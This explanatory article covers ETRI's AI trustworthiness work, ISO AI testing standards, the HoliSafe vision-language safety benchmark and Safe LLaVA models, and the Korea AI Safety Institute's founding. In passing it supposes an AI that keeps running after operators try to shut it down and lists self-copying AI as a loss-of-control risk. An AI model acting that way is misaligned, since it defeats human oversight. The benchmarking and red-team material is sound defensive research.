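# ETRI's AI trustworthiness and safety research and the origins of the Korea AI Safety Institute, 2020 to 2025

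## ETRI and South Korea's AI trustworthiness policy before the safety institute

The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) is a government-funded research laboratory in Daejeon, South Korea. Founded in 1976, it works on telecommunications, media, electronic components and artificial intelligence. In the early 2020s its researchers began studying what Korean policy calls AI trustworthiness, meaning whether an AI system is safe, explainable, transparent, robust and fair. In November 2024 the Ministry of Science and ICT opened the country's AI safety institute inside ETRI.

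ETRI had about 2,700 employees at the end of 2023, some 1,900 of them researchers, and a research budget of US$560 million, according to *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*, a profile on the website of the telecoms trade fair MWC Barcelona. Part of its funding is an operating grant from the science ministry for ETRI's own basic research. One project under that grant develops self-improving AI systems. Its 2022 annual report, ETRI's *자율성장형 복합인공지능 원천기술 연구*, gives a budget of 47.05 billion won for 2020 to 2025, all of it from the government. The ministry also finances national research programmes through a funding agency, the Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation (IITP), and ETRI carries out projects within them.

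### Trustworthiness and safety

The two terms overlap in Korean usage, which makes the documents easy to misread. The fullest official definition of trustworthiness dates from 13 May 2021, when the joint ministries (관계부처 합동), in *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략* (2021), the Strategy to Realise Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, described it as a set of criteria for dealing with AI's inherent risks and technical limits and for preventing harm as its use spreads. They then defined five attributes:

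- Safety: what the system does on the strength of the AI's judgements does not harm people or the environment.
- Explainability: people can understand the grounds for a result, or can at least reconstruct how it came about when something goes wrong.
- Transparency: users can know about and inspect the system's workings and its components.
- Robustness: the system keeps its intended performance under outside interference or extreme conditions.
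- Fairness: the system does not reach conclusions that discriminate against a group.

The ministries cited a typical trustworthiness problem, Amazon's recruiting system, which the company abandoned in 2018 because it recommended almost only men for developer and technical jobs.

The definition of AI safety that the Korea AI Safety Institute later adopted covers risks from technical limits, human misuse and loss of control over AI. Under this definition, a model that kept working after its operators tried to shut it down would be a safety problem, even if it treated every group alike and explained each step. By April 2025 the government had a separate budget item for such risks. The Korea Times (2025) reported 7.95 billion won for technology to address the "existential and potential risks" of highly capable, autonomous systems.

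Safety on the 2021 list was closer to product safety. One case the ministries cited was a Tesla in Taiwan that drove into an overturned truck its driving software had not recognised. Their example of a low-risk system was a chatbot. In a sample list of five safety checks, a self-driving car needed all five and the chatbot needed one, the exclusion of abnormal data from training. That ranking is outdated, since the models behind chatbots are now the main subject of AI safety research.

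### Ethics standards and the 2021 strategy

National policy on AI trustworthiness began with ethics standards, which the science ministry and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a policy research body, presented to the presidential committee on the "fourth industrial revolution" on 23 December 2020. According to the ministry's (과기정통부) release, *사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능(AI) 윤리기준* (Human-Centred AI Ethics Standards, 2020), a group of ethics specialists began comparing Korean and foreign codes in April, the ministry published a draft on 27 November, and a public hearing followed on 7 December.

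The drafters made "humanity" the highest value and derived three principles from it: human dignity, the common good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose. They also set ten requirements for putting the principles into practice, including privacy, respect for diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. Under the safety requirement, developers should try to give users a way to control a system that is making an obvious error or doing harm.

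The standards were not binding. The ministry called them a moral and self-regulatory norm and said they should not burden companies that pursue legitimate profit. The standards set no order of priority for principles that conflict, and left the people affected to work out a compromise. An appendix explains that the standards do not presuppose "strong" AI, meaning a system that is sentient, self-aware and able to think and act in earnest.

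The drafters hoped that ministries and industries would build their own detailed rules on this general base, and they went on to produce many. Digital Today later reported that the science ministry and KISDI had drafted new national principles to take account of the AI Basic Act, the general AI law that parliament passed in December 2024. They were also concerned that it was no longer clear how the various guidelines related to one another.

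In the same month as the standards, the start-up Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot that produced hateful remarks about sexual minorities. Users drew it into sexual conversations, and critics suspected that its training had violated people's privacy. Scatter Lab withdrew it after about a month. The joint ministries listed Iruda first among the cases they used to justify the 2021 strategy.

That strategy was more practical than the standards. For companies, the ministries planned a guidebook for developers, a procedure for checking whether a product met the guidebook, and a certificate for products that passed. Certification would be voluntary and run by industry associations, and the ministries were considering a government scheme only for fields such as medicine and transport. For users, they wanted the law to require disclosure of high-risk AI before a service begins, but they deferred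 any right to refuse it, demand an explanation or object. The last part of the plan was ethics teaching and self-check lists.

Most of this work went to public bodies other than ETRI. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which sets standards and certifies products, was to develop the framework for building and checking trustworthy systems. KISDI wrote the ethics checklists and supported ethics teaching. The National Information Society Agency worked on defining high-risk AI and revising laws, and the Software Policy & Research Institute surveyed policy and industry. IITP handled research and development. Work moved quickly at first. By the end of 2021, KISDI and TTA were presenting a checklist and a guidebook for public comment, as Jo reported in *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*.

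ETRI worked at a level below the ministries, conducting research projects and drafting technical standards, and does not appear in their division of labour. In one project on the quality and provenance of AI data, it took four national standards through a TTA committee.

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the government returned to the subject with a plan whose Korean title means "plan for securing AI ethics and trustworthiness". The OECD's policy database lists it under the English name of the 2021 strategy, *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new plan was prompted by generative AI, but it had the familiar aims of encouraging voluntary commitments by companies, building an institutional and technical base, and raising public awareness.

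### The research money and ETRI's share

When the ministries wrote the 2021 strategy, the state was already funding 29.5 billion won of trustworthiness research. About 18.5 billion went to explainable AI (2017 to 2021), 5 billion to finding and removing bias (2019 to 2022), and 6 billion to two projects on attacks against AI systems. ETRI's grant-funded project on self-improving AI had a budget about 60 per cent larger than all of this research combined. According to the ministries, the American defence research agency DARPA had put 183 billion won into comparable work between 2017 and 2021.

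The ministries proposed 45 billion won for explainability and 20 billion won for fairness from 2022 to 2026, amounts that had passed the government's preliminary feasibility review. A third project, on robustness, was still in planning and had no budget figure.

The research aims changed along with the funding. Earlier explainability work required developers to design a model for explanation from the start, and the explanations were mainly for developers. The new project was to add explanations to finished models through a plug-in and present them as expert reports or in dialogue. The ministries imagined an AI loss adjuster that would divide the blame for a car accident and write up its reasons. In fairness research, people had defined bias in advance for each field, then retrained the model on the whole corrected dataset. The new system was to read the relevant rules itself, identify where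 bias might arise, and choose a more limited fix, such as retraining on part of the data or changing part of the algorithm.

It is hard to establish how much of this money reached ETRI. The strategy credits the current fairness research to KAIST, a science and technology university, and names no recipients for the new projects. ETRI (2023) lists a project, running from April 2022 to December 2026, on AI that supports experts' decisions and explains the grounds for its judgements. The explainability budget is the most likely source of the project's funding, but this is an inference from how well the subject and dates match.

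ETRI's link to the Human-Centered AI Core Technology Development Project is better documented. In a webzine article on Safe LLaVA, its safer model for images and text, ETRI says the model was funded by this programme and a Korean large language model project, both supported by the science ministry and IITP. The article does not give the programme's total funding or ETRI's share. The 2021 strategy does not name the programme, so its 65 billion won for explainability and fairness cannot be assumed to be the programme's budget, let alone ETRI's income from it.

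### Jeong's survey of Korean experts

ETRI also employs policy researchers, including Jeong Sun-hwa (정선화), whose *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (2024) compares Korean and foreign experts' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The drafters of the 2020 standards had set that subject aside. ETRI published the comparison on 31 December 2024, five weeks after the Korea AI Safety Institute opened. According to a notice at the front, its contents are the researcher's views and not ETRI's official position.

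Jeong received answers from 96 Korean experts to a survey that opened with three questions about AGI in general. Fifty-one per cent named climate change as the greatest threat to humanity's survival, 27 per cent named nuclear war and 10 per cent AGI. On a seven-point scale of benefit against risk, 48 per cent leaned towards benefit, 28 per cent leaned towards risk and 24 per cent saw an even balance. Respondents could then pick up to three reasons why AGI is risky. Loss of control made up 20.7 per cent of the answers and bias only 6 per cent. A good part of the trustworthiness programme's money had gone to addressing bias, but the question was about AGI, so the answers are not a judgement of the programme.

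The main part of the questionnaire consisted of statements about what AGI developers should do, 30 of them compulsory and 20 optional. Jeong took the same 50 practices from an earlier survey abroad, converted the answers to a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), left out the "don't knows" and compared the means. Korean experts agreed less on 42 of the 50. These are the widest gaps:

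| AGI developers should… | Korean mean | Foreign mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| have a substantial part of their staff work on safety rather than capabilities | 0.33 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| increase computing power and data for the largest models only gradually | −0.17 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| not release models far more capable than existing ones | −0.69 | 0.64 | 1.33 |
| strongly consider offering powerful models only through an online interface | 0.20 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
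| commission a third-party audit before deploying a powerful model | 0.91 | 1.80 | 0.89 |
| register large training runs with the authorities | 0.29 | 1.06 | 0.77 |

The survey's only two negative scores both concern limits on how fast models may grow. People in a country whose developers are trying to catch up may plausibly see such limits differently, though Jeong's figures cannot confirm this. The two groups differed far less on testing and risk assessment. Both gave their highest scores to evaluating models for dangerous capabilities (1.66 in Korea, 1.88 abroad) and assessing risks before deployment (1.64 and 1.90).

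Respondents' professions mattered at least as much as their countries. Among the Koreans, AI developers had an average agreement of 0.83 and legal and policy researchers 1.23. Abroad, staff of AGI companies agreed most, at 1.54, followed by civil society groups at 1.36 and academics at 1.16. Korean legal and policy researchers thus agreed with these practices slightly more than foreign academics did, and much of the gap between the Korean and foreign averages seems to come from developers. However, the two surveys grouped respondents differently. Jeong counted developers at Korean companies, laboratories and universities together, while the foreign company group came from firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A different mix of respondents in either survey could have changed the overall averages considerably.

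The comparison also has smaller problems. The foreign answers are older, and the tables of means don't give the number of foreign respondents. The statement about releasing far more capable models was optional, so its mean may be based on fewer answers than the others. The Korean mean for monitoring deployed systems is 1.47 in the full table but 1.63 in the list of the five most popular practices. The list probably has the wrong label, because 1.63 in the full table is the mean for using alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model act as its developers intend. These problems should be too small to explain gaps of more than a full point, but they could explain differences of a tenth or two.

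## ETRI's testing standards and its safer vision-language models

The Korean and foreign experts in Jeong's survey agreed most strongly that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities. Two other groups at ETRI worked on how to do safety testing. Standards specialists wrote international documents on testing any kind of AI system. Computer vision researchers built a safety test for vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, and trained six such models to give safer answers.

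### International standards for data and testing

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Ha Suwook of ETRI led the first part of ISO/IEC 5259, an SC 42 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. When ETRI announced the series in August 2024, three of its six parts were complete: the overview and terminology, the requirements for managing data quality, and a framework for the process. The parts on data quality measures, governance and visualisation were still in progress.

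ETRI's larger project was ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI system testing. Jeon Jong-hong, a principal researcher at ETRI, proposed it and edited it with Stuart Reid, technical director of STA Testing Consulting, a testing firm that began as an ETRI start-up. SC 42 and the software testing committee spent five years developing it together, and ISO and IEC published it on 3 November 2025. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO uses for work that may later become a full standard. ETRI announced the result on 19 November, and Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* repeated its account almost unchanged.

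The specification adapts an existing series on software testing to systems that learn from data. As ETRI describes the method, a tester first lists and ranks the system's risks, then decides how much effort to put into each. Two stages are specific to AI. In data quality testing, the tester checks whether the training data are accurate, complete and representative. In model testing, the tester checks whether the trained model, in isolation, performs acceptably for its intended use.

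Two research projects on medical devices funded the work. For a model that looks for tumours in scans, for example, a tester might rank missed tumours as the main risk and check whether the training scans cover patients of all ages. Bias testing would then compare how many tumours the model misses in each age group. In adversarial testing, the tester would alter scans to make the model fail. Drift testing continues after a hospital starts using the model, because new scanners or new kinds of patients can make it less accurate.

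A model can go through all of these steps and still be unsafe, and the tests may show that it is. The specification sets out processes, stages and types of test, but someone still has to decide how many missed tumours are acceptable, and testers can easily overlook a risk that is not on their list. ETRI went further in its announcement, saying that the document created the verification and certification criteria that the AI Basic Act and the EU's AI Act require for high-risk systems. Test methods are only part of such criteria, since regulators must also decide which systems need testing and what counts as a pass.

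ETRI's other testing standards were unfinished at the end of 2025. Jeon is editing ISO/IEC 42119-7 on red team testing, in which people try to make a system fail or cause harm. Work began in March 2025, with a target date of December 2027. He and his colleagues also planned standards on AI benchmarks and on an ontology for AI testing. ETRI also proposed a Trustworthiness Fact Label, which would show consumers how far they can trust an AI product.

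### How Safe LLaVA works

Testing a vision-language model is harder than testing a text model, because a harmless question can become harmful next to a particular picture. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HoliSafe*, a paper by researchers at ETRI, KAIST and other institutions, sorted pairs of images and texts into five combinations:

| Image | Text | Pair | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | A drug-related picture and a question about how to misuse prescription drugs |
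| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | An identity card and a question about its features |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | An open car boot and a question about moving things unnoticed |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | A person with a disability and a request for a funny caption |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | An ordinary picture and an ordinary question about it |

A model should refuse the unsafe pairs and answer the safe ones. None of the six earlier benchmarks in the paper's comparison covered more than three of the combinations.

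The researchers collected 6,782 images, about two thirds of them from existing safety datasets and the rest from image generators. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the labels, and GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers. About a quarter of the images became the test set, HoliSafe-Bench, and the rest were used for training. HoliSafe-Bench has some 1,700 images by ETRI's count and over 4,000 questions. It covers 18 subcategories in seven categories: illegal activity, violence, hate, self-harm, privacy, sexual content and specialised advice.

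To make a model safer, the researchers attached a small classifier, the visual guard module, which sorts the input image into one of 20 classes. The classes are probably the 18 subcategories, sexual content (which has no subdivisions) and "safe". They then trained the guard and the model together on 10,215 HoliSafe pairs and about 10,000 examples that called for a normal answer. Training reduced both the difference between the guard's class and the image's true label and the difference between the model's text and the reference answer, which for an unsafe pair is a refusal. It adjusted the guard, the vision encoder that turns the image into numbers, and a small set of added weights in the language model.

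The guard outputs a class and a probability, while the language model writes the reply without direct steering from the guard. A June 2025 draft of the design was closer to steering, because it passed a trainable "safety meta token" to the language model along with the image data, and the model could use the token while writing. By November the researchers had built the system around the guard module instead, and they listed a guard that actively controls the answer as future work. Training the guard may still affect the answer indirectly by changing the vision encoder, but the design does not force the guard's class and the reply to agree.

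In its announcement, ETRI attributed the safer answers to the guard, but the paper's experiments suggest that the training data mattered at least as much. When the researchers varied the guard from two to five layers, the share of harmful inputs that got an unsafe answer stayed between 13.2% and 16.0%. That share rose from 10.4% to 19.2% as they increased the number of ordinary training examples from none to 15,000. Their comparison with two earlier safety-trained models, VLGuard and SPA-VL, cannot separate the guard's effect from the data's, because those models lacked the guard and were also trained on different data.

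Used as a classifier, the smallest model's guard was 89.0% accurate on HoliSafe-Bench. Lee and colleagues also report that it beat dedicated guard models from Meta, Google and others, but the scores in their text don't match those in their table.

ETRI applied the method to three families of openly available models, producing Safe LLaVA (7 and 13 billion parameters), Safe Qwen (7 and 32 billion), and SafeGem (12 and 27 billion), which is based on Google's Gemma.

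### The claim of a tenfold improvement

ETRI reported safe response rates on HoliSafe-Bench of 93% for Safe LLaVA and 97% for Safe Qwen, and an improvement of "up to 10 times" over existing open models. The improvement can only mean fewer unsafe answers, since a safe response rate cannot exceed 100%. Safe LLaVA's 93% implies an attack success rate (the share of harmful inputs that get an unsafe answer) of 7%. In the paper, ordinary open models have attack success rates of 52.5% to 79.1%, averaged over the four unsafe combinations. These are 7.5 to 11.3 times Safe LLaVA's rate, so ETRI's figure is fair on that basis. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safest commercial model in the comparison, has a rate of 20.8%, only three times Safe LLaVA's. A subheading in the announcement, "10 times safer than global standards", therefore overstates Safe LLaVA's result.

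Those baselines rest on the verdicts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of three commercial models that judged the answers. ETRI did not say which size of model its percentages describe, and both size and judge make a large difference. By Claude's verdicts Safe LLaVA was safe 91.2% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 95.8% at 13 billion. GPT-4o was a stricter judge:

| Base model | Attack success before (%) | After (%) | Reduction | Failures on harmless pairs, before and after (%) |
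|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 91.2 | 15.3 | 6.0 times | 3.1, 5.1 |
| LLaVA 13B | 87.5 | 5.6 | 15.6 times | 2.9, 5.7 |
| Gemma 12B | 67.1 | 13.3 | 5.0 times | 1.2, 1.8 |
| Gemma 27B | 67.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 times | 0.9, 2.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 75.3 | 11.8 | 6.4 times | 1.5, 4.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 81.8 | 4.4 | 18.6 times | 2.5, 2.6 |

The reduction was tenfold or nearly tenfold for the larger model in each family, and five- or sixfold for the smaller ones. The averages hide a weakness in Safe LLaVA 7B. GPT-4o judged that it failed on at most 1% of pairs with a harmful text, but on 43.7% of pairs that combined a harmful image with a harmless question. The 13-billion-parameter version failed on only 5.5% of those.

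ETRI's models had an advantage on this test because they had trained on the same categories, image sources and style of GPT-4o question, while their rivals had not. The scoring also helped them. The judges had to fail any response to an unsafe pair that did not clearly refuse, so a model that only described the identity card in the table above would have failed. A crude search for phrases such as "I can't assist" ranked the models almost exactly as the AI judges did. Lee and colleagues recommend the search as a cheap substitute for a judge, but the close match also suggests that the benchmark mostly measures whether a model refuses explicitly.

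Results on other groups' benchmarks are therefore better evidence, and they show a real but less even improvement. On MM-SafetyBench, unsafe answers fell from 60.2% for the original LLaVA 7B to 7.7% for ETRI's version. On VLSBench, which combines harmful images with harmless questions and gives credit for warnings as well as refusals, they fell from 93.4% to 30.2%, which is at least as good as the corresponding result on HoliSafe-Bench. The improvement was smaller on SIUO, a benchmark of harmless images and texts that become harmful together. Unsafe answers fell from 78.4% to 39.5% there, compared with a fall from 97.9% to 16.6% on ETRI's own pairs of this kind.

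Refusals of harmless questions weaken the result less. The table's failure rates on harmless pairs, which include irrelevant and harmful answers as well as refusals, never exceed 6%. The models' average scores on four tests of general ability fell by at most 1.2 points, although SafeGem 27B lost 4.9 points on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. The definition of "harmless" is a bigger concern. HoliSafe counts a request for a diagnosis or treatment of a specific condition as unsafe, so a model that refuses an ordinary medical question is recorded as safe. The refusal figures leave out these cases, which a user who wanted help would see as a drawback.

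### Korean models on a Korean version

The benchmark's Korean version has 4,146 pairs. In *A Safety Benchmark and Evaluation for Korean Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) ran it on four Korean models. Two of the three researchers work at ETRI and had also written the HoliSafe paper. The team reported attack success rates of 65.8% for HyperCLOVA X, 72.9% for VARCO, 73.6% for Kanana and 75.6% for A.X. The HyperCLOVA X figure may be slightly too high, since the model's rates for the four unsafe combinations average 63.4%.

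The models' weak points resembled those of the English-language models. HyperCLOVA X failed on 43.6% of pairs in which only the text was harmful and 85.3% of pairs in which only the image was harmful. All four models failed on more than 85% of pairs that were harmful only in combination. VARCO refused harmless questions most often, at 11.2%, but still gave unsafe answers to nearly three quarters of the harmful pairs.

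Kim and colleagues concluded that the Korean models lagged behind English-language ones, citing 52.3% for Qwen 7B. But three of the Korean models had only 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and answered questions in Korean, while Qwen had answered in English. Size or language could explain much of the difference. The study did not include Safe LLaVA or any of ETRI's other models, so it does not show how well their training carries over to Korean.

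### Use and scrutiny by other researchers

Lee and colleagues presented HoliSafe in June 2026 in the Findings programme of CVPR, a major computer vision conference. Researchers elsewhere seem to have used the benchmark more than the models. In May 2026, the ETRI team's collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, etri-vilab's *Safe-VLMs*, showed between 11 and 40 recent downloads for each model and about 1,060 for HoliSafe-Bench. However, *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a paper on a competing guard system, lists Safe Qwen 7B and Safe LLaVA 13B among guard models.

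One independent study, *Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that images are the weak point by testing two newer Chinese models, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. Qwen3-VL failed on 15% of pairs in which only the text was harmful and 84.5% of pairs in which only the image was harmful. Kimi-VL failed on 74% and 93%, respectively.

Yang and colleagues had much less success than ETRI when they trained these models on HoliSafe. Averaged over three versions of the training, Qwen3-VL's attack success rate barely changed, from 41.3% to 41.9%. Kimi-VL's fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, but its refusals of harmless questions rose from 3.0% to 13.7%. The version that helped Kimi-VL most on HoliSafe did not help on MM-SafetyBench, where attack success rose from 82% to 85%. The results may differ from ETRI's because Yang and colleagues added only 200 ordinary examples from outside HoliSafe,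 compared with ETRI's 10,000, and used no guard module.

They had more success with a separate detector trained on HoliSafe. Both models consist of many sub-networks, with a router that selects which of them process each piece of text. The detector reads the router's scores before the model begins its answer and substitutes a fixed refusal if the request looks unsafe. Unlike ETRI's guard, it controls whether the model answers at all. The error rate on HoliSafe, counting both unsafe answers and wrongful refusals, fell from 33.6% to 4.4% for Qwen3-VL and from 67.8% to 5.4% for Kimi-VL. The detector also blocked every attack in two other benchmarks, though it made Kimi-VL refuse 12% of harmless HoliSafe questions.

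*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six safety benchmarks, including HoliSafe. In the audit, 14 open models rated the risk of each case, first with the image and then from the question alone. Each score is the probability that a model rates a random unsafe case as riskier than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Without the image, the best model scored 0.914 on HoliSafe and the median was 0.831. With the image, the best score was 0.890. A model can therefore do well on much of HoliSafe from the question alone. The image files revealed almost nothing about the labels, as a rule based on image size labelled at most 56.1% of cases correctly.

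This is partly because of how HoliSafe reuses its images. It pairs the same safe image with both harmless and harmful questions. Barrios and Barrios matched safe and unsafe cases that shared an image, so only the wording could distinguish them. The matched pairs exclude harmful images with harmless questions, the combination on which Safe LLaVA 7B did worst, because HoliSafe classes every case with a harmful image as unsafe.

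## How the Korea AI Safety Institute was founded inside ETRI

The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) originated in a promise that South Korea's president made at an international summit in May 2024, rather than in ETRI's standards work or its safer models. The science ministry then placed the institute at ETRI. The ministry does not appear to have published its reasons for choosing ETRI, and a lawmaker challenged the choice two years later.

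### From Bletchley to Pangyo

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In July 2024, 유, 노 and colleagues surveyed foreign AI safety institutes for the Software Policy & Research Institute. They reported that Britain, the United States and Japan had set up institutes and agreed to share information, exchange staff, and cooperate on test frameworks for advanced models and on standards.

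South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. President Yoon Suk Yeol told the other leaders that South Korea would launch its own institute as "a node of the global network". The pledge is one sentence in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), just after his praise for the British and American institutes. He did not mention a host, budget or opening date.

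At a press briefing after the ministers' session on 22 May, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said the government planned to open a safety institute at ETRI because of public anxiety about the risks of AI. Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) reports that he also promised closer work with foreign institutes, watermarks for AI-generated content and more cooperation on international standards, but it includes no explanation from him of why ETRI was the right place.

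The closest thing to an argument for choosing ETRI came from its president, Bang Seung-chan, at a press conference on 27 June. A day earlier, the government had allowed state-funded laboratories to spend their technology royalties on staff, which in effect removed a cap on researchers' pay. ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, more than enough to outbid other laboratories for a director. Bang wanted a leading scholar and mentioned Ha Jung-woo, head of Naver Cloud's AI centre, as a candidate. Industry salaries were a serious obstacle. The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reported that Naver's chief executive had earned 600 million won in 2023 before bonuses, twice as much as one of the best-paid heads of a state-funded laboratory. But the government announced the new pay rule a month after Lee had named ETRI,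 so the rule is weak evidence of why the ministry chose ETRI.

In July, 유 and colleagues were still exploring what role a Korean institute should have. Officials visited Britain, the United States and Japan, and advisory and preparatory committees worked out the institute's functions. On 18 October the ministry presented the plan to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, a 25-member body that includes the prime minister, other ministers and private members. The committee formally approved a cloud computing plan at that meeting, but the institute's plan was only shared with it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. By then the plan called for three research divisions and an office in Pangyo, a technology district just south of Seoul, and aimed to make the institute the Asia-Pacific region's hub for AI safety.

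The ministry appointed Kim Myuhng-joo, rather than Ha, as the first director on 12 November. Kim was a professor at Seoul Women's University who specialised in information security and in ethical and trustworthy AI. MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that he was also a member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international policy forum, and that the ministry expected him to lead the country's cooperation with other institutes.

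That work began before the institute opened. On 20 and 21 November, Kim attended the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network had ten members, including the United States as chair, the European Union, Canada, France, Singapore and Japan. South Korea agreed to join Japan and Singapore in studying why AI gives different answers to the same question in different languages and cultural settings.

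Korea AISI opened in Pangyo on 27 November, just over six months after Lee's announcement. At the ceremony, Kim gave examples of the three kinds of risk in the institute's definition of AI safety. For the technical limits of AI, he listed malfunctions, false answers and bias. For human misuse, he listed hacking and deepfakes, and for loss of control, AI systems that copy themselves, AI weapons and superintelligence. Deepfakes were an early priority because the following year's budget already had money for work on them. Kim also announced plans for cooperation agreements with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan.

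### Sections, staff and partners

The three divisions of the October plan became three research sections, with a fourth section for support. Korea AISI's *Organization* gives their tasks:

- AI Safety Policy and International Collaboration: policy research, work with foreign institutes, the response to AI risks in national security, and reports on global trends.
- AI Safety Framework: identifying and classifying risks, developing a safety framework, evaluating AI systems and building the infrastructure for evaluation.
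- AI Safety Research: planning and carrying out basic research, and following trends in the field.

According to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy*, the policy section, besides its policy work, offers a consulting service, assesses the impact of AI technology and works with the safety and trust subcommittee of the National AI Committee, which South Korea's president chairs.

The October plan provided for ten ETRI employees at the start, staff on loan from other bodies, and about 20 new recruits after 2025. The institute opened with eight people from ETRI. The Asia Business Daily reported plans for 18 staff by January 2025 and eventually about 30. Neither the October plan as reported nor press accounts of the opening gave an overall budget for the institute. Its overall budget for 2026 was 8.9 billion won.

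The institute is administratively a unit of ETRI. ETRI's *Organization* lists it among the laboratories and divisions.

On the day of the opening, 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed an AI safety consortium around the institute and signed a memorandum on cooperation in research, policy and evaluation. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* names Naver, KT, Kakao, Seoul National University, KAIST and Korea University among the first members. Kim said each member had presented what it could contribute, and that the members would share solutions so that safety rules did not hold companies back.

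The consortium gave the institute access to expertise that eight people could not supply. It also made the institute a partner of companies whose products it might have to test. Naver develops HyperCLOVA X and Kakao develops Kanana, two of the models that did badly on ETRI's Korean safety benchmark.

Kim said at the opening that Korea AISI would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", meaning that it would help Korean companies deal with risks that might hurt them in foreign markets. In San Francisco, he had already talked to European officials about possibly exempting Korean firms from European rules if they complied with Korean AI law. South Korea had no general AI law yet, but Kim hoped parliament would pass one.

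Korea AISI's statement of purpose includes the competitiveness of Korean AI companies as well as the evaluation and reduction of risk. These aims are often compatible, because a Korean company selling abroad benefits from a test that foreign customers trust, and they will trust it only if the institute is willing to report bad results. But when a Korean model fails, the company's short-term interest is to keep the result quiet, and the institute has to decide which aim comes first.

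### The institute in the AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act gave the institute a legal basis. Parliament passed it on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025. In the English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025), Article 12 covers the institute, in a chapter on the bodies and plans for promoting AI and creating trust in it. The same chapter covers the government's master plans for AI (Article 6), the National AI Committee and its functions (Articles 7 and 8) and an AI Policy Center (Article 11).

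The science minister is responsible for the institute. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* summarises the minister's duty to "establish, designate, or operate" the bodies the law calls for, including a safety institute to research and analyse AI safety risks and work on cooperation. These are mostly tasks for a research institute, similar to those Korea AISI had taken on in November.

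The science ministry, not the institute, has the power to punish companies. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists grounds for fines that include failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, violating corrective orders and refusing government inspections. The ministry has said it will give companies a year's grace before imposing fines. Cooley describes the institute separately, with the bodies that support the law through policy and evaluation. Kim's promise not to act as a regulator therefore fits the law that followed, although the institute and the officials who decide on fines answer to the same minister.

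Parliament has since amended the Act. In the version of 20 January 2026, also translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the National AI Committee has become the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Article 12 still covers the institute, under the same heading.

### Was ETRI the right host?

The best practical argument for housing the institute in ETRI is speed. The institute opened six months after Lee named ETRI as the host and before there was a law to support it. A new public body would have needed its own payroll, accounts and hiring procedures, and probably legislation. ETRI could lend staff at once, and its administration was already used to handling government research money. The Pangyo office also put the institute closer to the companies it was supposed to help than a laboratory in Daejeon would have.

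Expertise is a less obvious reason for choosing ETRI. It had far more researchers than the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which mattered because the institute was to develop new evaluation methods as well as apply existing ones. TTA would have been a natural host if only certification experience had counted. It is not known whether the ministry compared the two in this way.

It is also not unusual for such an institute to be part of a larger organisation. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An institute with a parent body can still do serious testing if it has enough people, money and freedom to publish.

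Doubts about the institute's staff and money began the day it opened. The Asia Business Daily linked its shortage of staff to its status as an ETRI affiliate. The newspaper compared its eight employees with about 130 at the British institute, where salaries reportedly reached the equivalent of 200 million won.

In September 2026, Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament for the governing Democratic Party, proposed legal reform to address this complaint. Lee sits on the committee that oversees the science ministry and had obtained figures from the ministry and the institute. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, for ZDNet Korea, that the evaluation office had seven staff. One dealt with law and norms, and the other six tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, provide dangerous biological information or be prompted to bypass their safeguards. They had five servers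 with graphics processors (GPUs), two of them leased from a private cloud company.

Lee argued that ETRI's control made it hard to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently. Lee wanted to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and the power to make its own appointments, which suggests that Article 12 does not already guarantee any of these.

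The foreign figures make the Korean institute look tiny, but they count different things:

| Country | Staff | Who is included | Budget (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 | Technical staff of the evaluation office | 8.9 billion |
| Britain | About 200 | The whole institute, with over 100 technical staff | About 121.6 billion |
| United States | 34, to rise to 80 | "Related staff", not defined further | About 23.2 billion |
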